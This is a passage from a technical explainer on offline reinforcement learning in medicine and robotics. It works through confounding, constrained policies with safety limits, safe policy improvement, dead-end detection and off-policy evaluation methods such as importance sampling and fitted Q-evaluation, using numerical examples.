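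Offline reinforcement learning can also outperform cloning on nearly perfect data if only a few decisions are critical. A robot reaching for an object can approach it in many ways but must grip it correctly. Cloning uses the data to copy every detail of the approach, while a method that uses rewards quickly learns that most approaches are good enough. Cloning is at less of a disadvantage on a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. Intensive care probably involves both kinds of decision.

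Experiments with simulated robot arms tested these ideas. On three grasping tasks, cloning expert demonstrations succeeded in 15% to 33% of attempts. CQL succeeded in 86% to 92% when trained on the same amount of data from a deliberately noisy expert, because it could learn from the mistakes how to recover. When both methods had expert data, CQL's lead was smaller, and without careful tuning it did worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. Cloning also did better on one task with human demonstrations, opening a door with a robotic hand.

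Doctors often treat similar patients differently, but they usually have reasons for giving one patient a higher dose than another. The variation in hospital records is therefore different from the noise that the researchers deliberately added to the robot's actions, although the two look alike.

### Confounding

Suppose that doctors treat 500 severely ill and 500 mildly ill patients. They give most of the severe cases a high dose and most of the mild cases a low one:

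| | Deaths on high dose | Deaths on low dose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mild | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The high dose is better for both groups but looks much worse overall, because the patients who received it were sicker to begin with. Severity affects both the treatment and the outcome, which makes it a *confounder*.

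If the records include severity, adding it to the state removes the problem. The program compares doses separately among severe and mild patients, then averages over everyone. If all 1,000 patients had received the high dose, 40% of the severe cases and 5% of the mild cases would have died, or 22.5% overall. On the low dose, 30% would have died overall.

If the doctors judged severity at the bedside and nobody recorded it, the program has only the bottom row to learn from. More data then makes the wrong answer more precise. With 500 patients on each dose, the apparent difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 5 points. With 50,000 on each, the margin shrinks to about half a point, but the estimate stays around 15 points, while the true difference is 7.5 points in the other direction.

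More pessimism does not help either. Half of the patients received each dose, so coverage is excellent, with a ratio of 2 for a policy that always gives the same dose. CQL subtracts the same amount from both values, as does a penalty based on patient numbers, so the low dose still has the higher estimated value. Zhao notes more generally that CQL and IQL limit extrapolation but cannot recover a causal effect that the data do not identify.

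Even a policy that only imitates the doctors does worse than they did if it has no data on severity. It copies how often they used each dose but not their judgment about who needed it. It therefore gives each dose to half of the patients at random, and 26.25% of patients die. Under the doctors, 25.5% died, because they gave the high dose mostly to the patients who benefited most from it.

Confounding is harder to detect than poor coverage. Anyone can count how many patients received a dose, but the records do not show whether doctors acted on unrecorded information.

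### What sensitivity bounds can still say

Researchers who suspect a hidden confounder can calculate a range of possible answers. If they make no assumptions, the range is very wide. Of the 500 patients who received the high dose, 165 died. If the other 500 had also received it, anywhere from none to all of them might have died, so the death rate among all 1,000 would be between 16.5% and 66.5%. By the same reasoning, the rate if all 1,000 had received the low dose would be between 9% and 59%, so either dose could be better.

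A *sensitivity analysis* narrows the range by assuming a limit on how strong the hidden cause can be. Here, we can assume that no kind of patient is more than Λ times as common in one dose group as in the other. At Λ = 1 the groups are alike, and the plain comparison is correct. At Λ = 1.5, the low-dose patients would have died at a rate of at least 33%/1.5, or 22%, on the high dose. Averaging this with the 33% in the high-dose group gives a death rate of at least 27.5% if everyone had received the high dose. The high-dose patients would have died at a rate of at most 1.5 × 18%, or 27%, on the low dose. Averaging this with the 18% in the low-dose group gives at most 22.5% if everyone had received the low dose, so the low dose still looks better.

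The two ranges meet when Λ reaches about 1.83. Researchers can therefore report that the low dose is better unless some kind of patient is at least 1.8 times as common in one group as in the other, and ask doctors whether such an imbalance is plausible. Here severe patients are four times as common in the high-dose group, so any doctor who knew this would reject the conclusion. At Λ = 4, the death rate lies between 21% and 58% on the high dose and between 11% and 45% on the low dose. These ranges contain the true figures of 22.5% and 30%, but they overlap, so they do not show which dose is better. A cautious policy would leave the decision to the doctors.

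The bounds are most useful for a single decision. If a different hidden cause can distort each of 13 decisions by a factor of 1.5, the combined factor can reach 1.5¹³, or about 195, and bounds wide enough to allow for that would rule out almost nothing.

### Game logs and robot demonstrations

Confounding can occur only if whoever chose the action used information missing from the record. In a game, the record can contain everything the player used. When a program plays an Atari game, it chooses its moves based on the images on the screen, and the log can store those images. If it sometimes makes a random move, chance is the only other influence. Logs of human players are more likely to omit information the players used. Teammates may talk to each other, for instance, and a log of the screen would not contain what they said.

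Human demonstrations for robots have the problem more often, because the operator may see or feel something that the robot's sensors don't detect. Suppose an operator grips cracked cups gently, but the cracks don't show up on the robot's camera. Cracked cups break more often no matter how they are held, so gentle grips are associated with more breakages in the data. A robot trained on these data may learn to grip harder, just as the program in the hospital learned to avoid the high dose.

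Robot engineers can prevent this by making the operator work only from the robot's own camera, or by having the robot vary its grip at random. A hospital would not ask its doctors to ignore what they can see, and it can vary doses at random only within an approved trial.

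## Putting safety limits into a policy learned from records

A policy learned with CQL or IQL can still do serious harm if the reward leaves that harm out. High doses of vasopressors, for example, sometimes cut off the blood supply to fingers or toes, which surgeons may then have to remove. If the reward counts only survival, a patient who loses fingers scores the same as one who recovers fully. Researchers can subtract a penalty for such injuries from the reward, or set a limit that the policy must respect even if breaking it would save more lives.

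### A limit on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* gives every step a cost c, which measures harm, as well as a reward. The aim is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return, J_c(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. If γ is 1 and the cost is 1 for a patient who loses a finger or toe and 0 for anyone else, then J_c(π) is the share of patients injured. A limit of 0.05 allows five injuries per hundred patients.

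Suppose there are three possible policies:

| Policy | Survival | Injuries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aggressive | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Cautious | 0.76 | 0.01 |

The moderate policy is the best one that meets the limit. Real problems have far too many policies to list, so researchers often use the *Lagrangian method*, which puts a price on harm and adjusts the price until the policy meets the limit. It gives each policy the score

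L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [J_c(π) − d]

The multiplier λ is the price. The program finds the policy with the highest score at the current price, then changes the price in proportion to how far that policy is above or below the limit:

λ ← λ + η [J_c(π) − d], but never below 0

With a step size η of 5, the first three rounds go as follows. The scores leave out the term λd, which is the same for every policy.

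| Round | λ | Aggressive | Moderate | Cautious | Best policy's injuries minus limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.760 | +0.07 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.788 | 0.786 | 0.757 | +0.07 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.746 | 0.772 | 0.753 | −0.01 |

In round 3 the moderate policy is selected. Its injury rate is slightly under the limit, so the penalty falls by 0.05 a round. After seven rounds with the moderate policy, the penalty is back at 0.35. The aggressive policy is then selected for one round, and the cycle repeats. Over each eight-round cycle, the average injury rate is exactly 5% and average survival is 80.4%.

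Some versions of the method return this mixture and pick one of its policies at random each time. In a hospital, that would expose one patient in eight to a 12% risk of injury to use up the last percentage point of the limit. The moderate policy alone is much easier to defend.

### Why a fixed penalty is different

A fixed penalty keeps λ at one value chosen in advance. At 0.5, the three policies score 0.770, 0.780 and 0.755, so the program correctly chooses the moderate one. But if the aggressive policy saved 88% of patients, it would score 0.820 and be chosen, and 12% of patients would be injured. With a fixed penalty, a large enough reward can always outweigh the harm. Under the Lagrangian method, λ would rise past 1, where the moderate policy again scores highest.

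Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proved that, under certain conditions, every limit has a matching penalty that leads to the same policy. The right size is hard to find. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried five fixed penalties on a simulated drone that had to fly in a circle without leaving a safe area. With the three smallest, the drone's safety violations were between 2.5 and 18 times the limit. With the two largest, it had no violations but earned rewards of 0.47 and 0.39, compared with 0.49 when the program adjusted the penalty during training. The best fixed penalty was almost as good, but the researchers could identify it only by flying the simulated drone. With a looser limit, the gap widened to 0.65 for the adjusted penalty and 0.52 for the best fixed one that met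 the limit.

A limit isn't always the better choice. Many patients would accept a higher risk of losing a finger to raise their chance of survival by eight percentage points, and a strict limit on that risk rules out the trade. A limit makes more sense for harms that the people responsible have decided not to trade for any benefit.

### When the cost also comes from records

An agent that learns online can count the injuries its current policy causes and adjust λ accordingly, but one that learns offline has to estimate them by off-policy evaluation. In each round of Le and colleagues' algorithm, the program uses the current λ to learn a policy from the records, then estimates from the same records how much injury that policy would cause. It makes this estimate with an update like that of Q-learning, but replaces the best action in the next state with the action the new policy would take.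 The program then adjusts λ based on the estimate.

If the estimate is too low, λ stops rising too early, and the program reports that an unsafe policy meets the limit. This is especially likely with rare harms. If 20 patients in the records received a certain dose and none lost a finger or toe, the estimated risk is zero. But if the true risk were 10%, twice the limit, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no injuries among 20 patients. Choosing among many doses makes the error more likely, as it does with survival rates. With ten such doses, the chance that at least one has no recorded injuries is 73%. Zhao points out that even millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state.

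Le and colleagues proved that, with high probability, their final policy approximately meets every limit. Their proof needs the records to cover every sequence of actions that any policy might take, and the size of the possible error depends on this coverage. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, object that nobody knows how to measure this coverage in practice. With few records, it can be so poor that the guarantee puts no bound on the error.

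The algorithm worked well in simulation. Le and colleagues recorded 5,000 walks across a frozen lake, a grid with holes in the ice, and limited the chance of falling in to 10%, about three-quarters of the rate in the records. The learned policy stayed within the limit and reached the goal about as reliably as an agent trained online without the limit. In a car-racing game, the algorithm learned from about 1,500 recorded drives to limit both braking and distance from the centre of the lane. An older learning method, given the same penalties but only one round of training, did not stay acceptably close to the limits. Because the two methods also used different learning algorithms, the comparison does not show how much the repeated adjustment of λ contributed.

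### Results on simulated robots

Estimating harm in every round is slow, and the errors can build up. Chemingui and colleagues avoid this step with O3SRL, a program that keeps five candidate values of λ and draws one of them for every ten training steps. Gradually, it draws the values at which the current policy scores worst more often. If the policy exceeds the limit, it scores worst at the larger values, so the pressure to reduce harm increases.

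O3SRL and eight other methods were tested on eight tasks in which simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots had to move quickly or circle within safe boundaries. Only O3SRL kept its average penalty for safety violations within a strict limit on all eight tasks. It met a similar limit on six of seven further tasks, and the next best method met it on five.

The simplest way to learn a safe policy is to copy only the recorded episodes that met the limit. Policies learned this way exceeded the limit on seven of the eight tasks. Another method treated unrecorded actions as dangerous. It exceeded the limit on three tasks and earned almost no reward or a negative one on three others.

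O3SRL stayed within the safety limit on all eight tasks, but only when costs were averaged over three training runs. On one drone task, its mean cost was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Three costs can have that mean and spread only if two are nearly zero and the third is about twice the limit, so one of the three policies was unsafe. The researchers could discover this by running all three in a simulator, whereas a hospital would have to choose one without knowing whether it was safe. The researchers also needed the simulator to find a good upper limit for λ. When they lowered that upper limit from 5 to 2, O3SRL broke the safety limit on five of the eight tasks.

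### What an average can hide

Suppose a learned policy chooses treatments for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have kidney disease. Its choices injure 40 of these 200 (20%) and 10 of the other 800, for a total of 50, so the policy exactly meets a 5% limit. If doctors injure 5% of each group, the policy has the same average injury rate as the doctors but quadruples the risk for patients with kidney disease.

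The constrained method accepts this policy. Researchers can prevent that by giving patients with kidney disease their own limit and multiplier, but they then have to estimate the group's injury rate from a fifth of the patients. They also can't set a limit for a group that nobody has identified.

### No worse than current practice

*Safe policy improvement* compares the new policy with the behaviour policy π_b. The program may return a policy π only if it is confident that π is no worse:

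P[J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ] > 1 − δ

Here ζ is a small tolerance and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong, for example 5%. Suppose that 78% of patients survive under the doctors' policy and an estimated 81% would survive under a new policy. If the estimate is as precise as one from 400 patients, its lower 95% confidence bound is 77.8%, so the program keeps the doctors' policy. If it is as precise as one from 1,600 patients, the bound is 79.4%, and the program accepts the new policy.

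Algorithms that can withhold an answer in this way are called *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user specifies what the algorithm must avoid and the required level of confidence that it will do so. If the data don't support that confidence, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

Satija and colleagues require the new policy to be no worse on several objectives at once, such as survival and injuries. One of their two methods tests a candidate policy on records set aside for the purpose, as in the example above. The other lets the policy depart from the doctors' choices only where the records are plentiful:

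Σ e(s, a) |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε

The sum is over the actions in a state, and e(s, a) is the uncertainty about each action's effects. With a limit ε of 0.02, the policy can shift 10 percentage points of its choices between two treatments whose uncertainty is 0.1 each, but only 2 points if the uncertainty is 0.5 each. On 100 randomly generated grid problems, both methods kept the chance of returning a policy worse than the old one below the 10% limit the researchers had set, even with ten recorded episodes. A program that maximized a weighted sum of the objectives failed often, however much data it had.

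Satija and colleagues used the records of 20,954 sepsis patients. In 722 of the 750 states in their model, doctors most often gave no vasopressor. A program that maximized only survival recommended the drug in 562 of those states, and more than half of these recommendations were for large doses. Their method added a second objective, which was to avoid treatments with fewer than ten examples in the records. With equal weight on both objectives, it recommended vasopressors in 93 of the 722 states.

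The unconstrained program had an estimated return of 97.7 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 64.8 for the doctors. If that were true, nearly 99% of sepsis patients would survive, which is hard to believe. Satija and colleagues' method had an estimated return of 66.1 when it also aimed only for survival but had to do no worse than the doctors on both objectives. These figures all come from past records, and the researchers say their policies are not ready for use in intensive care.

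Safe policy improvement accepts the policy that harms patients with kidney disease, because its overall injury rate equals the doctors'. If researchers make injuries in that group a separate objective, the method rejects the policy, because its 20% injury rate in the group is clearly worse than the doctors' 5%. Adding objectives barely weakens the guarantee. But all these guarantees hold only if the recorded state contains everything that matters, so a harmful policy can pass the test if a confounder wasn't recorded.

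### Avoiding states with no way back

A *dead-end* is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues argue that hospital records too limited to reveal the best treatment may still reveal some that doctors should avoid.

Their method learns a value function Q_D with a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else, and no discounting. If −Q_D(s, a) is 0.8, then 80% of patients in state s who receive treatment a will die even with the best possible care afterwards. The method then limits how often a policy may choose the treatment:

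π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

With a value of −0.8, the policy may choose the treatment at most 20% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues adapted this rule from earlier work on agents that explore, which have a reason to try dangerous actions occasionally. A doctor with a better option should never choose such a treatment, so the values are more useful for warning doctors than for limiting how often a treatment is chosen. In a dead-end, every treatment has a cap of zero and no policy can obey the rule, so the warning has to come earlier, while some treatment can still help.

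The method uses a second value function, with a reward of +1 for survival, and flags a state or treatment only if both functions indicate danger. Fatemi and colleagues applied it to intensive-care records of sepsis patients and report that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, in some cases a full day before death. The estimated values also fell sharply four to eight hours before doctors intervened.

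These findings come from records alone, so confounding may distort them. A treatment that doctors reserve for patients who look hopeless will seem to lead to dead-ends. Fatemi and colleagues also note that neural networks tend to overestimate values, which reduces false alarms but makes the method miss dangerous treatments more often. In a warning system, missing a dangerous treatment is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

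This method counts only deaths, so if the treatment caused patients with kidney disease to lose a finger, the method would ignore that harm. If the harm were fatal, the treatment's value for these patients would be −0.2, and the policy could still give it to 80% of them. Even if the other 20% received the doctors' usual treatment, which has a 5% risk of death, 17% of the group would die.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

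Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define harm person by person. A treatment a harms someone if the outcome is worse than it would have been for the same person under a reference treatment a′. The *harm rate* in state x is the share of people for whom this is true:

HR(x) = P[Y(a) < Y(a′) | x]

Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outcomes the person would have under treatments a and a′. In the opening example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but the average harm rate is one half. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the average harm rate to one quarter.

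Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the harm rate is uncertain even with perfect data. Suppose a large randomized trial shows that 80% of patients survive on treatment A and 70% on treatment B. These results are consistent with two possibilities. Everyone who would survive on B might also survive on A, in which case A harms nobody. Or the 20% who die on A might all have survived on B, in which case A harms one patient in five.

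Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming how strongly the two outcomes are correlated. They recommend repeating the analysis with different correlations, since the data cannot identify the right one. They also assume that the records contain every confounder. Their method subtracts β × HR from the outcome of each decision and applies a form of Q-learning. Under further conditions, including good coverage, they prove that the learned policy's harm rate approaches that of the best policy for this penalized outcome. That rate could still be high, because a good enough outcome can outweigh the fixed penalty β. Limiting the harm rate directly leads to the same policy for a suitable β, but one first has to find that β.

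They tested the method on HIV treatment data from 8,916 synthetic patients, though they call the data real-world. With β at 5, the estimated harm rate fell from 27% to 8–11%, depending on the assumed correlation, and the average outcome fell by 13–16%. The test relied on estimated harm rates, so it cannot show whether those estimates were right.

If the state includes kidney disease, this definition shows the problem with the kidney patients most directly. The new policy injures 20% of them and the doctors' treatment injures 5%, so at least 15% of the group suffer an injury they would have avoided under the doctors. Averaging over all 1,000 patients hides this harm again, because the overall harm rate is between 3% and 5%, and a 5% limit on the average would accept the policy.

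### Hard exclusions

Clinicians can also forbid certain actions, such as giving a drug to which the patient is allergic. The programmer removes the forbidden action from the list available in that state, both when the program learns and when it recommends treatment. Zhao argues against enforcing such exclusions only through large negative rewards, because other rewards can outweigh them. He also warns that a limit on expected harm may be inadequate if a single rare violation is severe.

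A hard exclusion completely protects the patients with kidney disease from the treatment that injures them, but it does nothing if doctors don't know about the danger or the records don't show who has the disease. Clinicians must also choose exclusions with care. When Satija and colleagues removed from the training data every treatment with fewer than 100 examples in a given state, the policy learned by ordinary reinforcement learning had an estimated return of 11, far below the doctors' 66. Some of the rare treatments were probably essential for unusual patients.

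### Filters for robots, and free mistakes in games

Robot engineers can often calculate whether a command is dangerous before the robot carries it out. An *action filter*, also called a shield, uses the equations of motion to check each command and replaces any that could lead to an accident.

Suppose a robot cart is moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 0.6 metres away and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 2²/(2 × 4), or 0.5 metres, to stop. If it continues at the same speed for another tenth of a second, it will have only 0.4 metres left, which is too little to stop before the wall. The filter therefore overrides the command and brakes now. It works the same way whether the policy behind it is expert or untrained, so the robot can explore with the filter switched on.

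The protection depends on how accurate the equations are. On a wet floor that halves the braking power, the cart needs a metre to stop, and a filter whose equations describe a dry floor will act too late. The filter also needs a safe action to fall back on, such as stopping. Medicine usually lacks one, and it rarely has reliable equations for an individual patient. Insulin is a partial exception. Some pumps stop delivery when they predict that blood sugar will fall too low, but insulin already in the body keeps working.

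Games need no such protection during training. An agent can fall into the frozen lake 10,000 times, and each fall helps it measure the risk. After 10,000 episodes, its estimate of a 5% risk has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. It can then adjust λ using the measured risk of its current policy and repeat this as often as needed.

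## Estimating a policy's value without using it

An engineer can measure how good a game-playing policy is by letting it play, but medical researchers have to rely on off-policy evaluation instead. They need it to set the strength of CQL's penalty, to check whether a policy stays within a limit on injuries, and to decide whether the policy deserves a trial.

The quickest way to estimate a policy's value is to use the learning program's own estimate. This is usually far too high, because the program picked its actions for their high estimated values. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients to train policies for choosing drugs against blood clots. Over about 450 training runs, the programs' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate evaluation.

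### Reweighting the patients

*Importance sampling* averages the recorded outcomes but gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been more likely to choose. The weight of patient i is a product over all the decisions in the stay:

wᵢ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

With N patients, whose recorded returns are Gᵢ, the estimated value is

V_IS = (1/N) Σ wᵢ Gᵢ

In the state s′ from the earlier example, doctors give 10% of patients a low dose. Suppose a new policy always gives the low dose. Each patient who received it then has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, and everyone else has a weight of 0. If 60 patients in a new set of 500 happen to receive the low dose and 41 of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 10 × 41/500, or 0.82, although the true rate is 0.70. The estimate is too high mainly because ten more patients than expected received the dose.

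*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V_WIS = Σ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This gives 410/600, or 0.68. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain the trade-off. Ordinary importance sampling is unbiased, so its estimates would average to the true value over many sets of records. The weighted version is slightly biased, but it varies less and approaches the true value as the number of records grows.

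Both methods are correct only if the records cover every action the new policy might take and the probabilities π_b are right. Hospitals do not record these probabilities, so researchers estimate them from the same data, which, surprisingly, can improve the value estimate. In the example, the estimated probability is 60 out of 500, or 12%, which lowers the weight from 10 to 8.3 and the ordinary estimate to 0.68 as well. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) examines this effect for behaviour policies that depend on a patient's whole history.

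### Twenty decisions in a row

Suppose doctors choose the new policy's action half the time at each of 20 four-hour steps. The chance that they choose it at every step is (1/2)²⁰, so about one patient in 1,048,576 receives the policy's treatment throughout. That patient's weight doubles at each step and reaches 1,048,576, while everyone else's weight is 0.

With 20,000 records, there is a 98% chance that no patient followed the policy, in which case the importance sampling estimate is a survival rate of 0%. If one patient followed it and lived, the estimate is 1,048,576/20,000, or a survival rate of about 5,200%. The average over many such databases would be correct, but researchers have only one. The weighted version gives 100% if that patient lived and 0% if the patient died.

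Rewards along the way make the problem easier. A diabetes policy, for example, can receive a reward whenever blood sugar stays in range. Step-wise importance sampling weights each reward only by the decisions made before it, so a reward after three steps has a weight of at most 8 in this example. Gottesman and colleagues point out that in the sepsis problem, the only reward comes at the end.

Researchers often soften the policy too, for instance by evaluating one that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and otherwise picks another action at random. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a common way to avoid discarding most patients. But the patients it keeps can still have very little weight. With 25 actions, and doctors who split their choices evenly between the recommended dose and one other, a patient whose treatment departs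 from the policy once has only about 1/2,400 of the weight of one whose treatment never does.

### Effective sample size

*Effective sample size* indicates how many patients an estimate really depends on. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives the usual formula:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of patients if all weights are the same, and 1 if a single patient has all the weight. If one patient has a weight of 10 and nine others each have a weight of 1, it is 19²/109, or about 3.3.

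Gottesman and colleagues used a looser measure, the number of patients with nonzero weight. Of the 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, only 25 on average received treatment that matched the learned policy throughout. Even for a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action, the number was only 167. The 25 patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for all patients. When the effective sample size is low, the estimate therefore depends on a few patients, who may not resemble the rest.

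Rhee's effective sample size was 0.21% of the stroke patients, or about 94 people, even though each patient's treatment involved only two decisions. Doctors gave some of the treatments so rarely that a few patients had very large weights.

An estimate can be poor even when the effective sample size is high. Suppose a policy agrees with the doctors for half of the patients and would give the other half a drug that nobody in the records received. Each patient in the first half has a weight of 1, and each patient in the second half has a weight of 0. The effective sample size is half the database, which looks excellent, but the estimate contains no information about the new drug. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

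### Fitted Q-evaluation

The method that Le and colleagues used to estimate a policy's performance, and to check it against its limits, is called *fitted Q-evaluation*. It doesn't need any patient to have followed the whole policy. It begins with arbitrary values Q₀ and calculates a target for every recorded decision:

y = r + γ Qₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the new policy would take in the next state. The program fits a new function Qₖ to these targets by ordinary regression and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the policy's estimated value is the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' starting states.

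With enough data, fitted Q-evaluation estimates a policy's value correctly if the records cover the policy's actions, the state contains everything that matters, and the function can represent both the policy's values and the result of each update. Jiang and Li warn that the error from an unsuitable function is hard to measure from the data. For example, a network that gives similar doses similar values may estimate survival on the low dose in s′ at 0.75, because 80% of patients survive on the moderate dose.

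### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust* estimator starts from such fitted values and uses importance weights to correct them. For one patient, it works backwards from the last decision:

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γ V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Q̂ is the fitted value of an action, V̂ is the fitted value of the state under the new policy, and ρₜ is the ratio π/π_b for that single decision. The bracket measures how much better or worse things went than the fitted values predicted.

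In s′, the fitted value of 0.75 predicts that 45 of the 60 patients on the low dose will survive, but only 41 did. The correction is 10 × (41 − 45)/500, or −0.08, so the estimate falls to 0.67. On average, the correction removes the error in the fitted values if the probabilities π_b are right, and it is zero if the fitted values are right, even when the probabilities are wrong. With enough data, the estimator is therefore correct if either the probabilities or the fitted values are right, provided that the records cover the policy's actions.

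The table compares all four methods on two policies for s′. As before, all the patients received the drug, and the network wrongly estimates the probability of survival without it as 0.95.

| Method | Always low dose | Never the drug |
|---|---:|---:|
| Importance sampling | 0.82 | 0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.68 | No answer |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Doubly robust | 0.67 | 0.95 |
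| True survival | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The doubly robust method cannot correct the false 0.95, because no patient's outcome contradicts it. The method also multiplies the ratios over many steps, so it too depends on the effective sample size, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes.

### Weighting decisions instead of whole stays

A newer family of methods avoids the long product by weighting each recorded decision separately. The weight is the ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a) from the definition of coverage. Unlike the weight of a whole stay, it doesn't double with each further decision. The methods then estimate the policy's value from the weighted average of the recorded rewards.

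These weights, called occupancy ratios, are hard to estimate because nobody has seen which states the new policy would lead to. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines them with fitted values, so the estimate is accurate if either the ratios or the values are. More recently, researchers have learned the ratios by repeated regression, much as fitted Q-evaluation learns values. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) develops this approach without requiring the fitted function to be able to represent the result of every update.

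### Choosing between policies without trials

A learning program produces a different policy for each setting of its penalty, network size or training time, and researchers have to choose one. If they judge the policies on the same records they used for training, a policy that fits chance patterns in those records will score well. Tang and Wiens therefore divide the patients into two groups, learn the policies from one group and estimate each policy's value on the other.

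But the selected policy's score is still too high, because researchers chose the policy for its high score. Suppose that 20 policies all save 78% of patients, the same as the doctors, and that each estimate has an independent error of about two percentage points. On average, the best-looking policy will appear to save almost 82%. An unbiased estimate requires a third group of patients, not used in training or selection.

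Tang and Wiens compared four methods for ranking policies, and fitted Q-evaluation ranked them most accurately on simulated sepsis patients. Fitted Q-evaluation is slow because it requires fitting a new set of values for every policy. They suggest first discarding the weakest policies with weighted importance sampling, then using fitted Q-evaluation on the rest.

Fitted Q-evaluation has its own settings, which are hard to choose. In ordinary prediction, researchers compare a model's predictions with known answers in records set aside for testing, but no record contains the true value of a decision under the new policy. The obvious substitute is to compare each estimated value with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) explain in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* why this comparison can favour the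 wrong answer.

Suppose that half of the patients on a treatment improve and then always survive, while the other half get worse and always die. The correct values are 0.5 at the start, 1 after an improvement and 0 after a decline. Each patient's value changes by 0.5 at the first step and not at all at the second, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. Incorrect values of 0.75 after an improvement and 0.25 after a decline give each patient two changes of 0.25, whose squares add up to only 0.125. The incorrect values score better on the test because they split one unavoidable change into two smaller ones.

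Van der Laan and colleagues instead multiply each error by the difference between two candidates' values in that state, then average the products. If the values are correct, positive and negative errors cancel out in every state, so the average is about zero whatever the multiplier. For the wrong values above, the error and the difference are both −0.25 after an improvement and both 0.25 after a decline. Both products are positive, so their average is too, which shows that the values are wrong. The full method compares every candidate with all the others and subtracts a penalty for large differences between their values.

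On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the new method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament, a similar method from 2025. The two performed about equally well on a broader set of tests. The new method's guarantee only covers how its choice compares with the best candidate on the list, so if every candidate is badly wrong, its choice will be too.

### What confidence intervals leave out

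A confidence interval describes the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of patients. Jiang and Li give a simple version for unbiased estimators. With n patients, the error is at most

b √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where b is the range of possible values for one patient's weighted return. For plain survival b is 1, and 738 patients are enough for a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence. In the 20-step example b is 1,048,576, and the same margin would take about 800 trillion patients. Researchers usually prefer narrower, approximate intervals, but these can be absurdly confident. If nobody in the records followed the policy, every weighted return is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0.

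These intervals do not account for confounding. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients whose severity nobody recorded, 165 of the 500 patients on the high dose died. Importance sampling gives each of these 500 a weight of 2 and estimates that 33% of patients would die if everyone received the high dose. Weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust method also give 33%, with an interval of roughly 29% to 37%. The true rate is 22.5%. The four estimates match because they use the same incomplete records. Zhao therefore treats agreement between estimators as a useful check that does not remove their shared assumptions.

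Rhee's stroke study shows that a doubtful result can look convincing. The reward combined disability after three months with a penalty for early deterioration. Under fitted Q-evaluation, the learned policy scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors, with an interval of 0.006 to 0.014 and a p-value of 0.0002. Rhee then used a model to predict each patient's reward from their condition before treatment, and subtracted that prediction from the actual reward. The gain fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain.

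Rhee concludes that the original gain reflected how ill patients were at the start rather than how well the treatment worked. But subtracting a prediction based only on the starting condition should lower the value of both policies equally and leave the difference unchanged. The drop may therefore indicate errors in the fitted values, although the new reward also left out separate terms for death and near-full recovery. In either case, the narrow interval did not reveal the problem, because it came from 15 evaluations that reused the same patients and so mainly measured variation between training runs.

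### Benchmarks, and the test run that medicine lacks

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found no overall winner. The most successful one, which switches between fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust estimate, came within 10% of the best result in 30% of the conditions, compared with 24% for fitted Q-evaluation alone. In one comparison, longer episodes made the error about ten times worse, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policy that produced the records and the policy being evaluated made it a hundred times worse. In Enduro, an Atari racing game with episodes of 1,000 steps, no method that estimates values directly was clearly better than a plain average of the recorded returns.

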